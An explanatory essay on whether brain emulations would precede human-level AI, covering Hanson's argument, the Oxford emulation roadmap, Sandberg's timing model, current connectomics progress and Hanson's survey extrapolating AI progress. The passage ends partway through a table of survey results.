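# Whether brain emulations would come before human-level AI, and how long the interval would last

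## What is being compared, and the argument in outline

A brain emulation is a hypothetical computer program that reproduces the working of one scanned human brain closely enough to think and act as that brain would. The economist Robin Hanson, who calls such programs "ems", has argued that they will probably arrive before anyone builds human-level artificial intelligence by the usual methods of writing and training software. If he is right, there would be a period when ems did most of the work. His critics usually reply that ordinary AI will get there first, or that it will follow ems so closely that the period between them will be too short to matter.

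The order matters because the two kinds of machine could be very different. Hanson told Horgan in *When Simulations Replace Reality*, an interview for Scientific American's blog network, that ems would have mostly the same range of desires as people, whereas programmers can choose what desires to put into software they write. Much of what economists and psychologists know about people should therefore apply to a society of ems, though it is less clear whether it would apply to other kinds of AI.

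### Emulation and simulation

Hanson explains ems by comparing them to moving a program from an old computer to a new one. A programmer can watch the old program, guess how it works, and write a new one that behaves the same way. Or the programmer can write an emulator, which makes the new machine behave like the old one, and run the old program without finding out how it works. An em is the second approach applied to a brain. Hanson told Horgan that it would require three technologies: cheap enough computers, brain scans with enough spatial and chemical detail, and models of how each kind of brain cell processes signals.

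In *Whole Brain Emulation*, a technical roadmap from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) define emulation more exactly. A simulation mimics a system's outward results, while an emulation also mimics its internal causal dynamics. Suppose a system's state x(t) changes with its input I by the rule x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), and its output is O(t) = g(x(t)). A second system, with state X(t), rule F and output function G, simulates the first if, starting from a matching state, it gives the same outputs for the same inputs, within some tolerance. It emulates the first if F is also the same rule as f, up to a one-to-one relabelling of the states.

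Brain emulations probably cannot meet the strict version, because brains are likely to be chaotic, so tiny differences at the start would grow until the copy and the original behaved differently. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest a softer standard, which requires only that the model's errors be smaller than the brain's own noise, so that whatever the em does is something the original might have done. Even this assumes that there is some scale, perhaps that of the synapse, below which a simple summary can replace the fine detail. If no such scale exists, they say, emulation is infeasible.

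The builders of an emulation would need to understand less than someone designing a mind. They would need to know how cells respond to their inputs, and enough about higher-level brain function to tell which data matter and whether the model is working. They would not need to know why a given piece of cortex is laid out the way it is.

Sandberg and Bostrom also set out levels of success. The lowest are a parts list, a complete scan, and a database that combines the two. Next is a model that shows basic brain activity such as sleep and waking, then one with the full range of human behaviour and learning, then one that is recognisably a particular brain and keeps most of its memories and skills. The level after that is an emulation that can fill a social role, for example by doing every task in some normally human job. Hanson's argument is about labour, so it requires this level. The economic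 argument does not depend on whether an em would be conscious.

A chatbot trained to imitate a person from their letters and messages is not a brain emulation. By the roadmap's definitions, it is at most a simulation of how the person writes. Nobody scanned a brain to make it, its inner workings need not resemble the person's, and it has no access to memories and skills that the writing didn't record. A good chatbot might still pass the roadmap's "personalized Turing test" for an evening, meaning that people who know the person could not tell whether the replies came from the person or the chatbot.

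### Ordinary AI and the human level

Ordinary AI here means AI that people build by writing or training software without copying a particular brain. Hanson calls this AI by "the usual methods" in "Researcher Returns Diminish", a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, and glosses the phrase as "hand-coded algorithms including statistics". The word "ordinary" is needed because Hanson counts ems as AI too. In *Q&A With Robin Hanson* (2016), an interview with MIT's Initiative on the Digital Economy, he describes them as one of the standard routes to human-level AI. A research proposal by Hanson lists two other routes, both of them ordinary AI: a steady accumulation of software tools and a dramatic breakthrough in the architecture of minds.

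Human-level AI means AI that can do nearly all paid work as well as people and at no greater cost. Hanson (1994), in *If Uploads Come First*, suggests that such AI is still missing if output falls by a substantial fraction when the amount of human labour falls by a substantial fraction. This can be true even if computers beat people at many specific tasks and people with computers are many times more productive than people without them. The definition includes cost because a program that could do a lawyer's job, but for ten times the lawyer's fee, would leave most lawyers employed.

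### Cases near the line

The most important hard case is the language model, a network trained on an enormous quantity of human text, which counts as ordinary AI in this comparison. Its abilities come from training, so a narrow reading of "hand-coded" would exclude it from Hanson's usual methods. But in his post "Idea Talkers Clump", which Book and Sword's *Why Does Research Clump?* reproduces in part, Hanson describes the rival scenario as AI based on "explicit coding (including machine learning code)". Language models fit that description because people write the code that does the learning and do not copy any particular brain.

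Language models fit the reasoning behind the distinction less well, though. In 1994 Hanson compared emulation to porting software and AI to rewriting it from scratch, and he expected AI to be slow because designing intelligence requires understanding it. Language model developers don't port a brain, but they don't design the model's skills piece by piece either. So although Hanson's wording covers language models, one of his main reasons for expecting slow progress may not apply to them.

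Brain-inspired AI is easier to classify. According to Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (Stanford HAI), the depth of vision networks follows the layered processing of the visual system, and their convolutions (the same small filter applied across the whole image) follow the orderly map of the visual field in the cortex. Engineers put these general principles into code without copying any individual's memories. Both Hanson's wording and the roadmap's definition make such networks ordinary AI, even if the principles come out of research whose goal was emulation.

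A network trained on one person's neural recordings is harder to classify. Suppose electrodes record the activity of a large share of a volunteer's neurons for a year, and engineers train a network to reproduce it. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson (2016) defines an em as a device "arranged to closely mimic the patterns of signals sent in a particular human brain", with that human's mental habits and styles. He does not mention a scan in this definition, so a good enough network would qualify. The procedure he describes in 1994 requires a scan, because the builders must identify each small unit of the brain, its internal state and its connections. For Sandberg and Bostrom, a network that matched the signals through unrelated machinery would be a simulation of the brain, not an emulation.

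In practice, the recordings would probably capture too little of the person for the network to be a borderline case. They cover only what the brain did during recording, so a memory that never came up that year would leave little trace in the data even if it was present in the wiring. The network would then be ordinary AI that strongly resembled one person. If it somehow kept most of the person's memories and skills, it would be an em by Hanson's definition, and employers would have no reason to treat it differently from other ems.

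The roboticist Hans Moravec, writing for Edge, raised the opposite case, in which a very powerful optimising compiler (a program that rewrites other programs to run faster) might turn a neuron-level brain simulation into efficient code that gives the same outputs but looks like traditional AI. On the strict definition, the code is no longer an emulation once the internal rule changes. But it came from a scan and would still act as the scanned person would, so it is more natural to call it an em that works in an unusual way. If engineers could then reorganise the mind itself, the label would matter less, because Hanson treats substantial modification of brains as one of the developments that would end the period he describes.

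### Measuring the time

Hanson mostly measures time in economic doublings. He puts the doubling time of today's world economy, the time it takes total output to double, at roughly fifteen years. If output doubled every month instead, it would grow about four-thousandfold in a year.

Objective time is calendar time, while subjective time is time as an em experiences it, which depends on how fast its hardware runs. Hanson calls an em that runs at 1,000 times human speed a kilo-em, and elsewhere describes that speed as typical. A kilo-em would live through about 83 subjective years in one calendar month. In a 2016 exchange with a critic on the economics site Econlib, Hanson remarked that very little happens to biological humans during the em era.

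That era begins when ems are cheap enough to displace humans in almost all jobs, and it ends when the economy changes again on a similar scale. Hanson guesses that it might last a year or two. If it lasted eighteen months, ems running at the typical speed would experience it as 1,500 years.

The interval between the two technologies is the calendar time between the first cheap ems and the first human-level ordinary AI, whichever comes first. It is the same as the em era only if ems come first and ordinary AI ends their era.

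### How the debate developed

In *The Age of Robots* (1993), Moravec was sceptical of the emulation route. He thought directly imitating nervous systems was very slow, partly because examining a working brain in detail is tedious, though he allowed that new instruments might change that. Hanson's essay appeared the following year in the magazine Extropy. It already contained the main idea, that emulation might succeed while AI was still too hard, and the claim that the resulting era could be long for those living in it at high speed.

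The 2008 roadmap grew out of a workshop in Oxford in May 2007, in which Hanson took part. In the roadmap, Sandberg and Bostrom concentrated on scanning, modelling and computing, and left out the social and economic consequences. They noted that another technology, such as AI, might overtake emulation, and that nobody had a clear measure of how far away AI was. Hanson covered the economics in his book, published in June 2016 and revised for the paperback two years later.

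By Hanson's account, some readers found the premise too weird and others found it not weird enough. A critic at Econlib (2016) took the first view, insisting that the world economy would never double in a year, let alone a month. Anders Sandberg, in aleph.se's *Review of Robin Hanson's The Age of Em*, reported the second complaint, that the em era might soon give way to something far more radical, and cited Scott Alexander, who had reviewed the book in Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2016). Hanson answers the second group in "Researcher Returns Diminish." His estimates did not shorten much in later years. In September 2019, in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he still thought human-level AI was probably at least a century away.

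In a passage that aleph.se reproduces, Hanson gives the exact future his book describes less than one chance in a thousand. He expects his analysis to be useful in at least 30% of futures if his key assumptions hold, and in at least 10% whether or not they hold. The two figures would be consistent with about a one-in-three chance that the assumptions hold, but both are minimums, so their ratio is weak evidence for that estimate.

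### The argument

The reasoning can be set out in seven steps.

1. Ems are feasible within roughly a century.
2. Ordinary AI, at its past rate of progress, needs centuries to reach human level.
3. So ems come first.
4. An em economy doubles about once a month.
5. When cheap ems arrive, many economic doublings still separate them from human-level ordinary AI.
6. Ems do not speed up AI research much more than they speed up innovation in general.
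7. So the em era is long enough to matter.

Premise 1 matters less than it appears to. The argument depends on which technology comes first, and a date for ems shows that only when combined with a date for ordinary AI. Hanson writes in Overcoming Bias that his estimate of a century "isn't central", because ems could take many centuries and still come first if ordinary AI took longer.

Premise 2 supports both the claim that ems come first and premise 5, since Hanson expects ordinary AI to be less than halfway to human level when ems appear. If ordinary AI progresses much faster than he thinks, it may reach human level before ems appear, or so soon afterwards that there will be few doublings in between. Bayesian Investor's *AGI Timelines* (2016), published days after the book, identified slow progress in non-em AI as one of the book's most important assumptions, and that seems right.

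Premise 5 also assumes that ordinary AI advances roughly in step with the rest of the economy, so that faster growth brings it closer in calendar time without reducing the number of doublings still to go. Premise 6 supports this assumption. If a large population of fast ems could push AI research far ahead of the rest of the economy, fewer doublings would remain, but Hanson allows for only a modest effect of that kind. Premise 4 then converts doublings into months, which makes the era short in calendar time, so the conclusion holds only if the era is measured in doublings or in the subjective time of ems.

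There are two main objections. The first is that ordinary AI will reach human level before anyone can emulate a brain, so the em era never happens in the form Hanson describes. The second is that even if ems come first, ordinary AI will follow almost at once, perhaps "a few hours later", as Hanson words the objection. Hanson points out that people who make this second objection seldom doubt that an em economy would grow very fast, so his dispute with them is almost entirely about premises 5 and 6.

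## When brain emulations could arrive

Nobody can build a brain emulation until scanning, cell models and affordable computers are all ready, so the timing depends on whichever is ready last. A thousandfold improvement in computers would not bring emulations sooner if neuroscientists still didn't know how brain cells behave.

Computing, microscopy and neuroscience also advance for different reasons. Sandberg and Bostrom noted in 2008 that demand from games, business and science pays for faster computers whether or not anyone wants to emulate a brain, while microscopy and neuroscience depend mostly on research grants. A few tasks, such as handling large amounts of brain tissue and working out a cell's properties from its image, had almost no backers outside emulation research. They thought progress on those tasks was the hardest to forecast.

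How much warning people get before human brain emulations arrive depends on which requirement is met last. If it is computing power, researchers will probably emulate mice and then larger mammals first, and everyone will have years of warning. If it is cell models, computers may already be cheap by the time the models are good enough, and the step from small animals to humans could be quick.

### How much detail an emulation needs

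The computing power needed to emulate a brain depends on how finely the program has to model it, which nobody knows. Sandberg and Bostrom listed eleven levels of detail, from a few hundred high-level modules down to quantum states. For most levels, they estimated the number of parts to simulate and the computation each would take. An electrophysiological model, for instance, divides the brain's cells into about 10¹⁵ small compartments. Updating each compartment takes about 1,000 operations and happens 10,000 times a second, for a total of 10²² operations per second.

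They then asked when $1 million would buy that much computing, using two price trends. Processing gets ten times cheaper every 6.4 years on the slower trend, taken from ordinary computers, and every 3.7 years on the faster one, taken from supercomputers.

| What the model tracks | Memory (terabytes) | Operations per second | Year $1 million buys the processing (slower / faster trend) |
|---|---|---|---|
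| Firing of each neuron and strength of each connection | 8,000 | 10¹⁸ | 2042 / 2019 |
| Also ion channels and currents within each cell (electrophysiology) | 10,000 | 10²² | 2068 / 2033 |
| Also concentrations of metabolites and neurotransmitters | 10⁶ | 10²⁵ | 2087 / 2044 |
| Also concentrations of proteins | 10⁷ | 10²⁶ | 2093 / 2048 |
| Individual molecules | 3 × 10¹⁴ | 10⁴³ | 2201 / 2111 |

With a $1 billion budget, the dates are 19 years earlier on the slower trend and 11 years earlier on the faster one.

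In an informal poll at the 2007 workshop, most of the experts guessed that the right level was in the first three rows. Two were more hopeful about coarser models, and two thought early emulations might have to track the states of protein complexes. Even within the majority's range, a model with metabolites needs ten million times as much computing as one with only firing and connections, which would arrive 45 years later on the slower trend and 25 years later on the faster. Sandberg and Bostrom concluded that human emulation should be possible before mid-century if electrophysiological models are enough. On the slower trend, this is true only for the billion-dollar project.

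Seventeen years later, in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) still listed the necessary level of detail among the field's central open questions. On the report's website, *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, they estimate that a human-scale simulation needs 1 to 3 petabytes of memory and about 10¹⁹ operations per second, within roughly a factor of ten of the roadmap's figures for the simplest row. They think the main hardware constraints are now memory and moving data between chips, rather than raw processing speed.

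### Sandberg's timing model

Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, turned the requirements into a probability distribution. A Monte Carlo model draws its uncertain inputs at random many times over and counts how often each result comes up. Sandberg generated 100,000 imaginary futures, and for each one the program drew:

- a level of detail, centred on electrophysiology with a spread of about one level;
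- a hardware budget between $1 million and $1 billion;
- a future path for the price of computing, from an S-shaped curve that the program fitted to a random sample of past data;
- a year within the next thirty when serious work on brain-scale scanning begins;
- the time from that start to a working scanner, with a mean of 10 years and a standard deviation of 10;
- the time from that start to adequate cell models, with a much wider standard deviation of 30 years.

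Ems arrive when the last requirement is ready:

T(em) = max( T(hardware), T(scanning), T(neuroscience) )

Among the futures in which ems arrived, the median arrival date was 2064. A quarter had ems by 2053 and three quarters by 2080, but only 2.4% had them before 2040. Some writers give the median as 2059, which comes from an earlier version of the paper that used different data on computer prices.

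All these dates assume that ems eventually arrive. In a fifth of the runs, computers levelled off before they could run a brain, and with the older price data this happened in about half. Sandberg warns against treating these shares as real probabilities. They depend on the S-shaped curve, which assumes a minimum price for computing.

When Sandberg used a plain exponential curve, without that floor, the median moved half a century later, to 2115, rather than earlier as one might expect. This is because the exponential follows the long-run trend and misses the faster improvement after 2000. Sandberg writes that other data and curves do not change his conclusions drastically, which is hard to accept given a shift this large.

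The neuroscience input is weaker still. Sandberg calls it the hardest part to estimate, because nobody can tell which past projects it resembles until much of the work is done. He also says the model mostly combines his own guesses. The 2064 date therefore shouldn't carry much more weight than one informed person's consistently worked-out view from 2014.

Hanson's em era begins with cheap ems, but the first em may not be cheap. Sandberg estimates that an em starts to compete with human workers when the hardware to run it costs about $1 million. In 56% of his model's scenarios, computers are the last requirement to arrive, so the hardware for the first em costs between $1 million and $1 billion. At the roadmap's rates, a thousandfold fall in price takes 11 to 19 years, so the em era could begin that long after the first em. In the 35% of scenarios where neuroscience comes last, ems could be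 cheap from the start.

### What neuroscientists can do now

Wiring diagrams have become much cheaper to produce. The first diagram of a worm's nervous system cost about $16,500 per neuron in the 1980s, according to *Building Brains on a Computer*, a 2026 essay by Schons, who led the 2025 report project. Recent projects on small animals such as fruit flies cost about $100 per neuron. Researchers now have complete diagrams for ten worms and two fruit flies.

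Researchers are nowhere near mapping a whole mammalian brain. The largest piece of mouse brain densely mapped so far is a cubic millimetre of visual cortex, with about 120,000 of the animal's 70 million neurons. The largest piece of human brain is about the same size, or 0.00007% of the whole. Software traces each cell through the images, but people have to correct its mistakes, which can take forty hours or more for a single mouse neuron. Schons estimates that these corrections alone cost about $1,000 per neuron in rodents. For a whole-brain map to cost $1 billion, the full cost per neuron would have to fall to $10 for a mouse and one cent for a human.

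There is some reason to expect the cost of mapping a brain to fall steeply. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust estimated that mapping a mouse brain would take up to 17 years, with $200–300 million for imaging and another $7–21 billion for human correction. Schons now thinks it could be done in about five years for $100 million. In expansion microscopy, researchers swell the tissue until ordinary light microscopes can pick out synapses, and they can also stain proteins that an electron microscope would miss. Protein "barcodes" give each neuron its own colour, which makes it easier to trace. Google's PATHFINDER software reduces human correction by a factor of about 80. Nobody has yet combined these methods on a whole mouse brain, so the $100 million is a projection.

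Recording neural activity is further behind. A wiring diagram shows which cells connect but not fully how each cell responds, so modellers also need recordings from living brains. Nobody has recorded an adult animal's whole brain cell by cell. The best attempts in the worm *C. elegans*, which has about 300 neurons, captured half of them for a few minutes while the worm was unable to move. Researchers have covered about 80% of the brain in larval zebrafish and can record up to about a million neurons in mice. But calcium imaging, the usual method for large recordings, typically takes 1 to 30 pictures a second, too slow to follow a neuron's individual firings.

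Critics of emulation often point out that the wiring diagram of the worm C. elegans was published in 1986, yet no one has faithfully emulated the worm. Schons answers that it is unusually hard to record, because it twists and swings its head faster than tracking software can follow, and that some larger animals are easier. This is a fair explanation of the delay. But it also implies that in four decades with a complete diagram of the worm's 300 neurons, no one has worked out what they do from the diagram alone, which is a bad sign for any plan that relies on doing so in larger brains.

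In 2024, a group at UC Berkeley modeled the fruit fly brain using the real wiring of all 140,000 neurons. They sent simulated sugar signals into its taste neurons and let the activity spread. Each model neuron's firing rate depended on the strength of its inputs and whether they were excitatory or inhibitory. The firing roughly matched recordings from real flies, and the model reproduced a single act of feeding and grooming. The researchers silenced most of the virtual brain to get this result, and the model can't fly, court or learn.

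Researchers at Fudan University simulated all 86 billion neurons of a human brain on a supercomputer with 14,000 GPUs (the chips that run most AI). The simulation ran at 1/120 of real speed, so about five minutes of brain time took ten hours. The researchers used simple neuron models and estimated the wiring from an MRI scan, which is far too coarse to show single cells. They gave each neuron about 600 connections, a fifth to a tenth of the real number. The simulation is good evidence that computers are approaching the size brain emulation requires, but almost no evidence about scanning or cell models.

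### Schons's dates for a mouse and a human

Schons thinks researchers could build an accurate, well-tested emulation of a brain with fewer than a million neurons, such as a fruit fly's, in three to eight years, probably for around $100 million. If they succeed, he guesses that a convincing mouse emulation could follow in the 2030s for about $1 billion, and the first human one by the late 2040s for tens of billions. He calls these figures optimistic, with large error bars. The costs could easily be ten times higher, and the mouse emulation could take ten years longer and the human one 20 to 50 years longer. His range for the first human emulation therefore runs from the late 2040s to the late 2090s, and Sandberg's median falls well inside it.

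In May 2026 the Allen Institute, a research organisation in Seattle, gave the same three to eight years for the fish and the fly and said that human emulation was probably a few decades away. One of the institute's investigators co-wrote the 2025 report, so this is not an independent estimate. The institute also said that models of the mouse still covered only parts of the brain, such as a column of visual cortex with 230,000 neurons.

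The most informative near-term result will probably come from zebrafish. Researchers at Harvard, Janelia and Google recorded 70,000 neurons in one larva during behavioural tasks, then scanned the same animal's brain with an electron microscope. Schons expected the full wiring diagram during 2026. Having both kinds of data from one animal lets modellers test how much of a brain's activity they can predict from its structure.

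Schons's later dates depend heavily on the answer. In the 1980s, electrodes could sample about five cells 200 times a second, or 1,000 measurements a second. Optical methods now sample a million cells 20 times a second, or 20 million measurements a second. Measuring every neuron 200 times a second would take 14 billion measurements a second for a mouse and 17 trillion for a human. If recording kept improving at the pace of the past forty years, it would reach the mouse in about 25 years and the human in about 55, well after Schons's dates. He summarises the past gain as only a thousandfold, which would make both waits longer. Light also scatters in deep tissue, so recording may not keep improving as fast as it has.

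Schons knows this, and expects that for large brains researchers will increasingly infer what neurons do from wiring and molecular data, an approach he calls speculative. The late 2040s date therefore depends on that inference working, and working fairly soon.

Cost and funding are uncertain too. Schons estimates that the first human wiring diagram alone would cost about $100 billion at today's equipment prices. That is more than the tens of billions he allows for the whole human emulation, so his budget must assume that scanning gets much cheaper. A short summary published with the report, also titled *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (2025), estimates that the world has spent roughly $0.5 billion a year on basic neuroscience over the past two decades. A $20 billion project would cost as much as forty years of spending at that rate.

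Hardware looks less likely to cause the delay. Schons estimates that a human simulation with the simplest neurons would need about 20,000 GPUs. At tens of thousands of dollars each, they would cost several hundred million dollars, far above Sandberg's $1 million threshold. But if prices fell at the roadmap's rates, the cost would drop below that threshold in 10 to 17 years, before the human emulation is due. That would no longer hold if an emulation needed electrophysiology or finer detail, which would multiply the required computing by thousands or more.

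### The rules of learning

A brain changes as it works, on timescales from milliseconds to months. Neurons fire within milliseconds. A busy synapse becomes temporarily weaker or stronger over tens of milliseconds or longer, and modellers can already represent this with one to three extra numbers per synapse. Long-term changes in synaptic strength develop over minutes to hours. Some of the tiny spines that carry synapses appear or vanish over hours to days, and the branches of neurons grow and retract over months.

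Sandberg and Bostrom thought that the slow changes would add little to the computing needed, but the rules behind those changes are hard to find. A modeller would want to predict how a synapse will change over a day from its type, chemical state and past activity. Whole-brain recordings last only minutes to hours, and wiring diagrams come from dead tissue, so they show each synapse only once. Researchers can follow a small number of synapses in a living animal for months, but they can't also track all the signals and chemistry that might explain why one synapse grew and its neighbour didn't. More than 200 known neuromodulators (chemicals that alter how neurons respond) may also play a role, and most current models leave them out.

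The emulation literature covers this problem less than any other of its size. Zanichelli and colleagues write that their report gives only a glimpse of plasticity, the general term for such changes. On their website, they require a minimal brain emulation to have nearly all the neurons, accurate wiring, a variety of cell types, and activity on the timescale of neural firing, but they do not list learning. Schons does list plasticity as a necessary part of an emulation, and adds that no existing model has all the necessary parts.

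For some scientific purposes, a model with fixed synapses would be good enough. Sandberg and Bostrom suggest that an emulation could leave out the birth of new neurons if it only had to run faithfully for a few days. But an emulated worker whose synapses never changed could hold a thought only as long as the neural activity lasted. It might carry on a sensible conversation for a few minutes, but by the afternoon it would have forgotten the morning's meeting, and it would never learn a new colleague's name or how to use new software.

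Language models can do useful work with fixed connections because the software feeds the conversation so far, or a file of notes, back into the model at each step. A frozen em could also keep notes, but it would read them no faster, relative to its thinking, than a human does, and it would not remember having written them. Employers might still find uses for it, for instance by restarting the same saved state for each ten-minute task. That would be valuable, but it falls well short of displacing humans in almost all jobs, which the em era requires.

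If the rules were only nearly right, an em might pass every test in its first hour, then grow forgetful or erratic over weeks of experience as small errors in its learning accumulated. Developers would have to run ems for long stretches of subjective time to detect such problems, although ems that ran faster than humans would need less calendar time.

In Sandberg's model, all of this belongs to the neuroscience term, which has the widest spread. Even a 30-year spread may be too narrow, because he centred it on a date soon after large-scale scanning begins, and better scans alone do not show how synapses change.

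### Generic and individual emulations

Schons says his dates for human emulation do not apply to a model of a specific person with that person's memories and personality. He expects researchers to pool data from many brains to get enough coverage, so the first emulations should be generic. The economy Hanson describes runs on copies of particular people, whom employers choose because they are already very good at their jobs. On the roadmap's scale of success, Schons is forecasting a species-generic emulation, while Hanson's economy needs at least an individual emulation that can also do a job.

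How much later the individual kind would come depends on which data researchers pool across brains. They could pool cell models without much harm. If a type of neuron follows nearly the same rules in everyone, measurements from a thousand brains can help to emulate any one of them. But they could not pool the wiring, because a lawyer's knowledge of contracts presumably lies in the pattern and strength of her own synapses. Averaging them with a plumber's would probably produce an em unable to do either job.

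A scan of a whole human brain would come from one person, but to emulate that individual, the scan has to show how strong each synapse is, as well as where it is. If researchers can read the strengths from each synapse's size and proteins, making an individual em may take little more work than making a generic one. If they have to fill in typical values for each type of cell, the em could lose much of what the person had learned while still behaving like a human brain in general.

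There is some evidence that the brain's physical structure stores the skills an employer would want. Sandberg and Bostrom point out that people have recovered, with their identity intact, from comas and from cold-water near-drownings in which brain activity stopped for a time. A scan of dead tissue would lose the person's current thoughts and probably their most recent memories, but it might preserve their skills. The roadmap suggests testing this by training a simple animal, scanning it, and checking whether the emulation still has the trained response. The fly feeding model can't serve as such a test. An emulated snail that remembered its training would be much better evidence for Hanson's premise than another simulation with billions of neurons.

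Alternatively, a generic em with a human brain's full capacity to learn could perhaps become a worker through education. Someone could educate it once and then make enough copies to meet demand. The education might take twenty subjective years, though fast hardware could fit those into much less calendar time. However, the learning rules would have to support something like childhood development as well as keep an adult up to date. The resulting worker would also not be a copy of any particular human, so it would not be an em by Hanson's definition, and it would be harder to predict from what economists know about people.

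So the emulations that Schons puts in the late 2040s probably could not yet do the work in Hanson's economy. For cheap ems of skilled people who can keep learning, the second half of this century seems a more reasonable guess, and a date after 2100 would not be very surprising. Hanson's estimate of roughly a century allows for most of that range. It leaves ordinary AI several decades to reach human level first.

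## Extrapolating past AI progress: why Hanson expected centuries

Hanson thought ordinary AI would need much longer than several decades to reach human level. His main evidence was the answers to a question he began asking experienced AI researchers in 2012.

Hanson worked in AI from 1985 to 1993, at Lockheed and then at NASA. In 2012 he returned to a conference on probability in AI and compared the work there with what he remembered. In *AI Progress Estimate*, he guessed that over the previous twenty years researchers in his area had covered 5 to 10% of the distance from where they started to human-level ability, and he had noticed no acceleration. The demonstration that impressed him most was a program that wrote sentences describing simple videos. Human judges thought that about 27% of its sentences were true and that 8% described something important in the video. He considered this real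 progress on a very hard problem, with a long way still to go.

He asked a few other veterans at the conference the same question, and over the next five years he also asked experts he met at talks and workshops. He wanted to know how far their subfield had come in the last twenty years, as a share of the distance to human-level ability, and whether progress was speeding up. He wanted them to judge each subfield as people had defined it twenty years earlier, because otherwise researchers could redefine it in hindsight as whatever had gone well.

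The replies below come from Hanson's post and from AI Impacts' *Hanson AI Expert Survey* (2014). The last column shows how long the remaining distance would take at the same rate.

| Year | Respondent | Subfield | Covered in 20 years | Pace | Years left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | A few conference attendees | Probability in AI | 5–10% | Steady | 180–380 |
| 2012 | Melanie Mitchell | Analogical reasoning | 5% | Steady | 380 |
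| 2012 | Murray Shanahan | Knowledge representation | 10% | Steady | 180 |
| 2013 | Wendy Hall | Computer-assisted training | Under 1% | No answer | Over 1,980 |
| 2013 | Claire Cardie | Natural language processing | 20% | No answer | 80 |
| 2013 | Boi Faltings | Constraint satisfaction | Already past human level | No answer | 0 |
| 2014 | Aaron Dollar | Robotic grasping | Under 1% | Faster | Over 1,980 |
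| 2014 | Timothy Meese | Early vision in humans | 5% | Slower | 380 |
| 2015 | Francesca Rossi | Constraint reasoning | 10% | Slower | 180 |
| 2015 | Margaret Boden | None in particular | 5% | No answer | 380 |
| 2015 | David Kelley | Big data analysis | 5% | Faster | 380 |
| 2016 | Henry Kautz | Language | 10% | Faster | 180 |
| 2016 | Jeff Legault | Robotics | 5% | Faster | 380 |
| 2017 | Thore Husfeldt | Human-understandable explanation | Under 0.5% | No answer | Over 3,980 |

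Most of the answers are 5 or 10%. The reports on acceleration vary more. Everyone who called progress steady answered in 2012. From 2014 on, four people said it was speeding up and two said it was slowing down. One of those two, Meese, studies human vision rather than AI. Kelley, Kautz and Legault all placed the speed-up within the previous five years. So by 2016 Hanson's survey showed signs that the rate was changing, though they came from very few people.

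### From percentages to centuries

If a subfield covers a fraction f of the distance in twenty years, the whole distance takes 20/f years at that rate:

20 / 0.10 = 200 years

20 / 0.05 = 400 years

Hanson gave the range of "two to four centuries" in io9's *What will life be like when digital brains outnumber humans?* Twenty of those years have passed, so 180 to 380 remain. He was more cautious in his blog post, where he said only that there was probably at least a century to go, and maybe a great many centuries.

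The calculation assumes that the respondents know where the end point is. A researcher can remember what programs could do in 1992, but has to imagine what a human-level program would need. Changing an answer from 10% to 5% adds two centuries to the estimate, and probably no one can tell those two apart when at least 90% of the distance remains.

The extrapolation also assumes a constant rate of progress. Suppose instead that a subfield covers 5% of the distance to human level in its first twenty years, and that the distance it covers doubles in each twenty-year period after that. It would then reach human level in fewer than 70 more years, compared with 380 more years at a constant rate.

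In his 2019 interview with AI Impacts, Hanson argued that most innovation consists of many small improvements, which gave him a reason to expect steady progress. Even in academic research, the most cited papers receive a relatively small share of all citations, and this pattern is much the same in every field. If AI is similar, no single discovery should cover much of the remaining distance to human-level AI. But small improvements can come faster when more people, money and computers go into finding them, so the rate of progress can change even if progress is smooth.

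The result also depends on how many subfields have to reach human level. If all of them do, the date depends on the slowest one, which is about 4,000 years away by Husfeldt's answer. Hanson used the typical answer instead, which in effect assumes that human-level AI arrives when the median subfield reaches human level. This assumption fits his view of intelligence. He told io9 that people have inherited "a vast storehouse of tricks", and that there are no five magic equations that would make machines smart at everything. If he is right, success in one subfield should help little with the others.

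### Why he asked about the past

AI researchers who give a date for human-level AI often say it is 40 or 50 years away. Hanson doesn't think anyone should believe them. His argument relies on the difference between forecasting a project by thinking through the project itself (the inside view) and forecasting it from how long similar work has taken (the outside view). People who take the inside view usually expect to finish too soon.

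He also thinks people reason differently about near and distant things. A researcher thinking about AI in general will rely on a simple theory and neglect the messy details, but when she thinks about problems she has worked on for twenty years, she will remember the obstacles that nobody has overcome. Hanson compares this to how people readily predict that they will have a happy marriage, but are much less sure how next week will go with the person they are seeing.

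Forecast dates can also change a great deal with the wording of the question. In 2016 Katja Grace, who founded the AI Impacts project, surveyed 352 AI researchers. The median answer was 2061 when she asked when machines would accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers, but 2138 when she asked about automating every occupation. Alexander notes in *Through a Glass Darkly* that Grace regarded these as two ways of asking the same thing.

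Hanson's own career also made him wary. In *This Time Isn't Different*, he recalls that he quit a physics PhD in the 1980s partly because an article about AI had inspired him. He later concluded that similar booms had occurred every few decades for centuries, and that each time people predicted machines would soon put everyone out of work. Meanwhile, machines kept displacing workers at a slow and fairly steady rate.

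These are good reasons to distrust the dates, but weaker reasons to trust the percentages, because only half of Hanson's question is about the past. Researchers can remember how far their field has come, but they have to guess how far it still has to go, and they may be as confused about that as they are about dates. *Are AI surveys seeing the inside view?* (Grace, 2015) lists nine possible reasons why the two kinds of question got such different answers. One is that the inside view is too optimistic, as Hanson believes. Others are that either question might be hopelessly hard, that his few respondents might work in slow subfields, and that Hanson might somehow inspire agreement, since he asked in conversation and got answers close to his own.

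Hanson told AI Impacts that past progress is a good guide to future progress only while researchers have similar problems, tools, colleagues and incentives.

### The same question in a larger survey

Grace's 2016 survey included a version of Hanson's question. Researchers said how long they had worked in their subfield and what fraction of the distance to human level it had covered in that time. AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* applies Hanson's method to 107 of the 111 answers, leaving out people who thought their subfield had already arrived. For someone with t years in a subfield who reports a fraction f, the number of years left, counting from 2020, is

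t/f − t − 4

where the 4 stands for the years between the survey and 2020. Like Hanson, AI Impacts assumes that human-level AI arrives when the median subfield reaches human level.

| Group | Median years from 2020 | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Hanson's respondents | 372 | 2392 |
| Everyone in the 2016 survey | 36 | 2056 |
| At least 20 years in their subfield (8 people) | 142 | 2162 |
| At least 10 years (38 people) | 86 | 2106 |
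| Less than 10 years (69 people) | 24 | 2044 |
| Named machine learning or deep learning as a whole | 32 | 2052 |
| Named a narrower subfield | 44 | 2064 |

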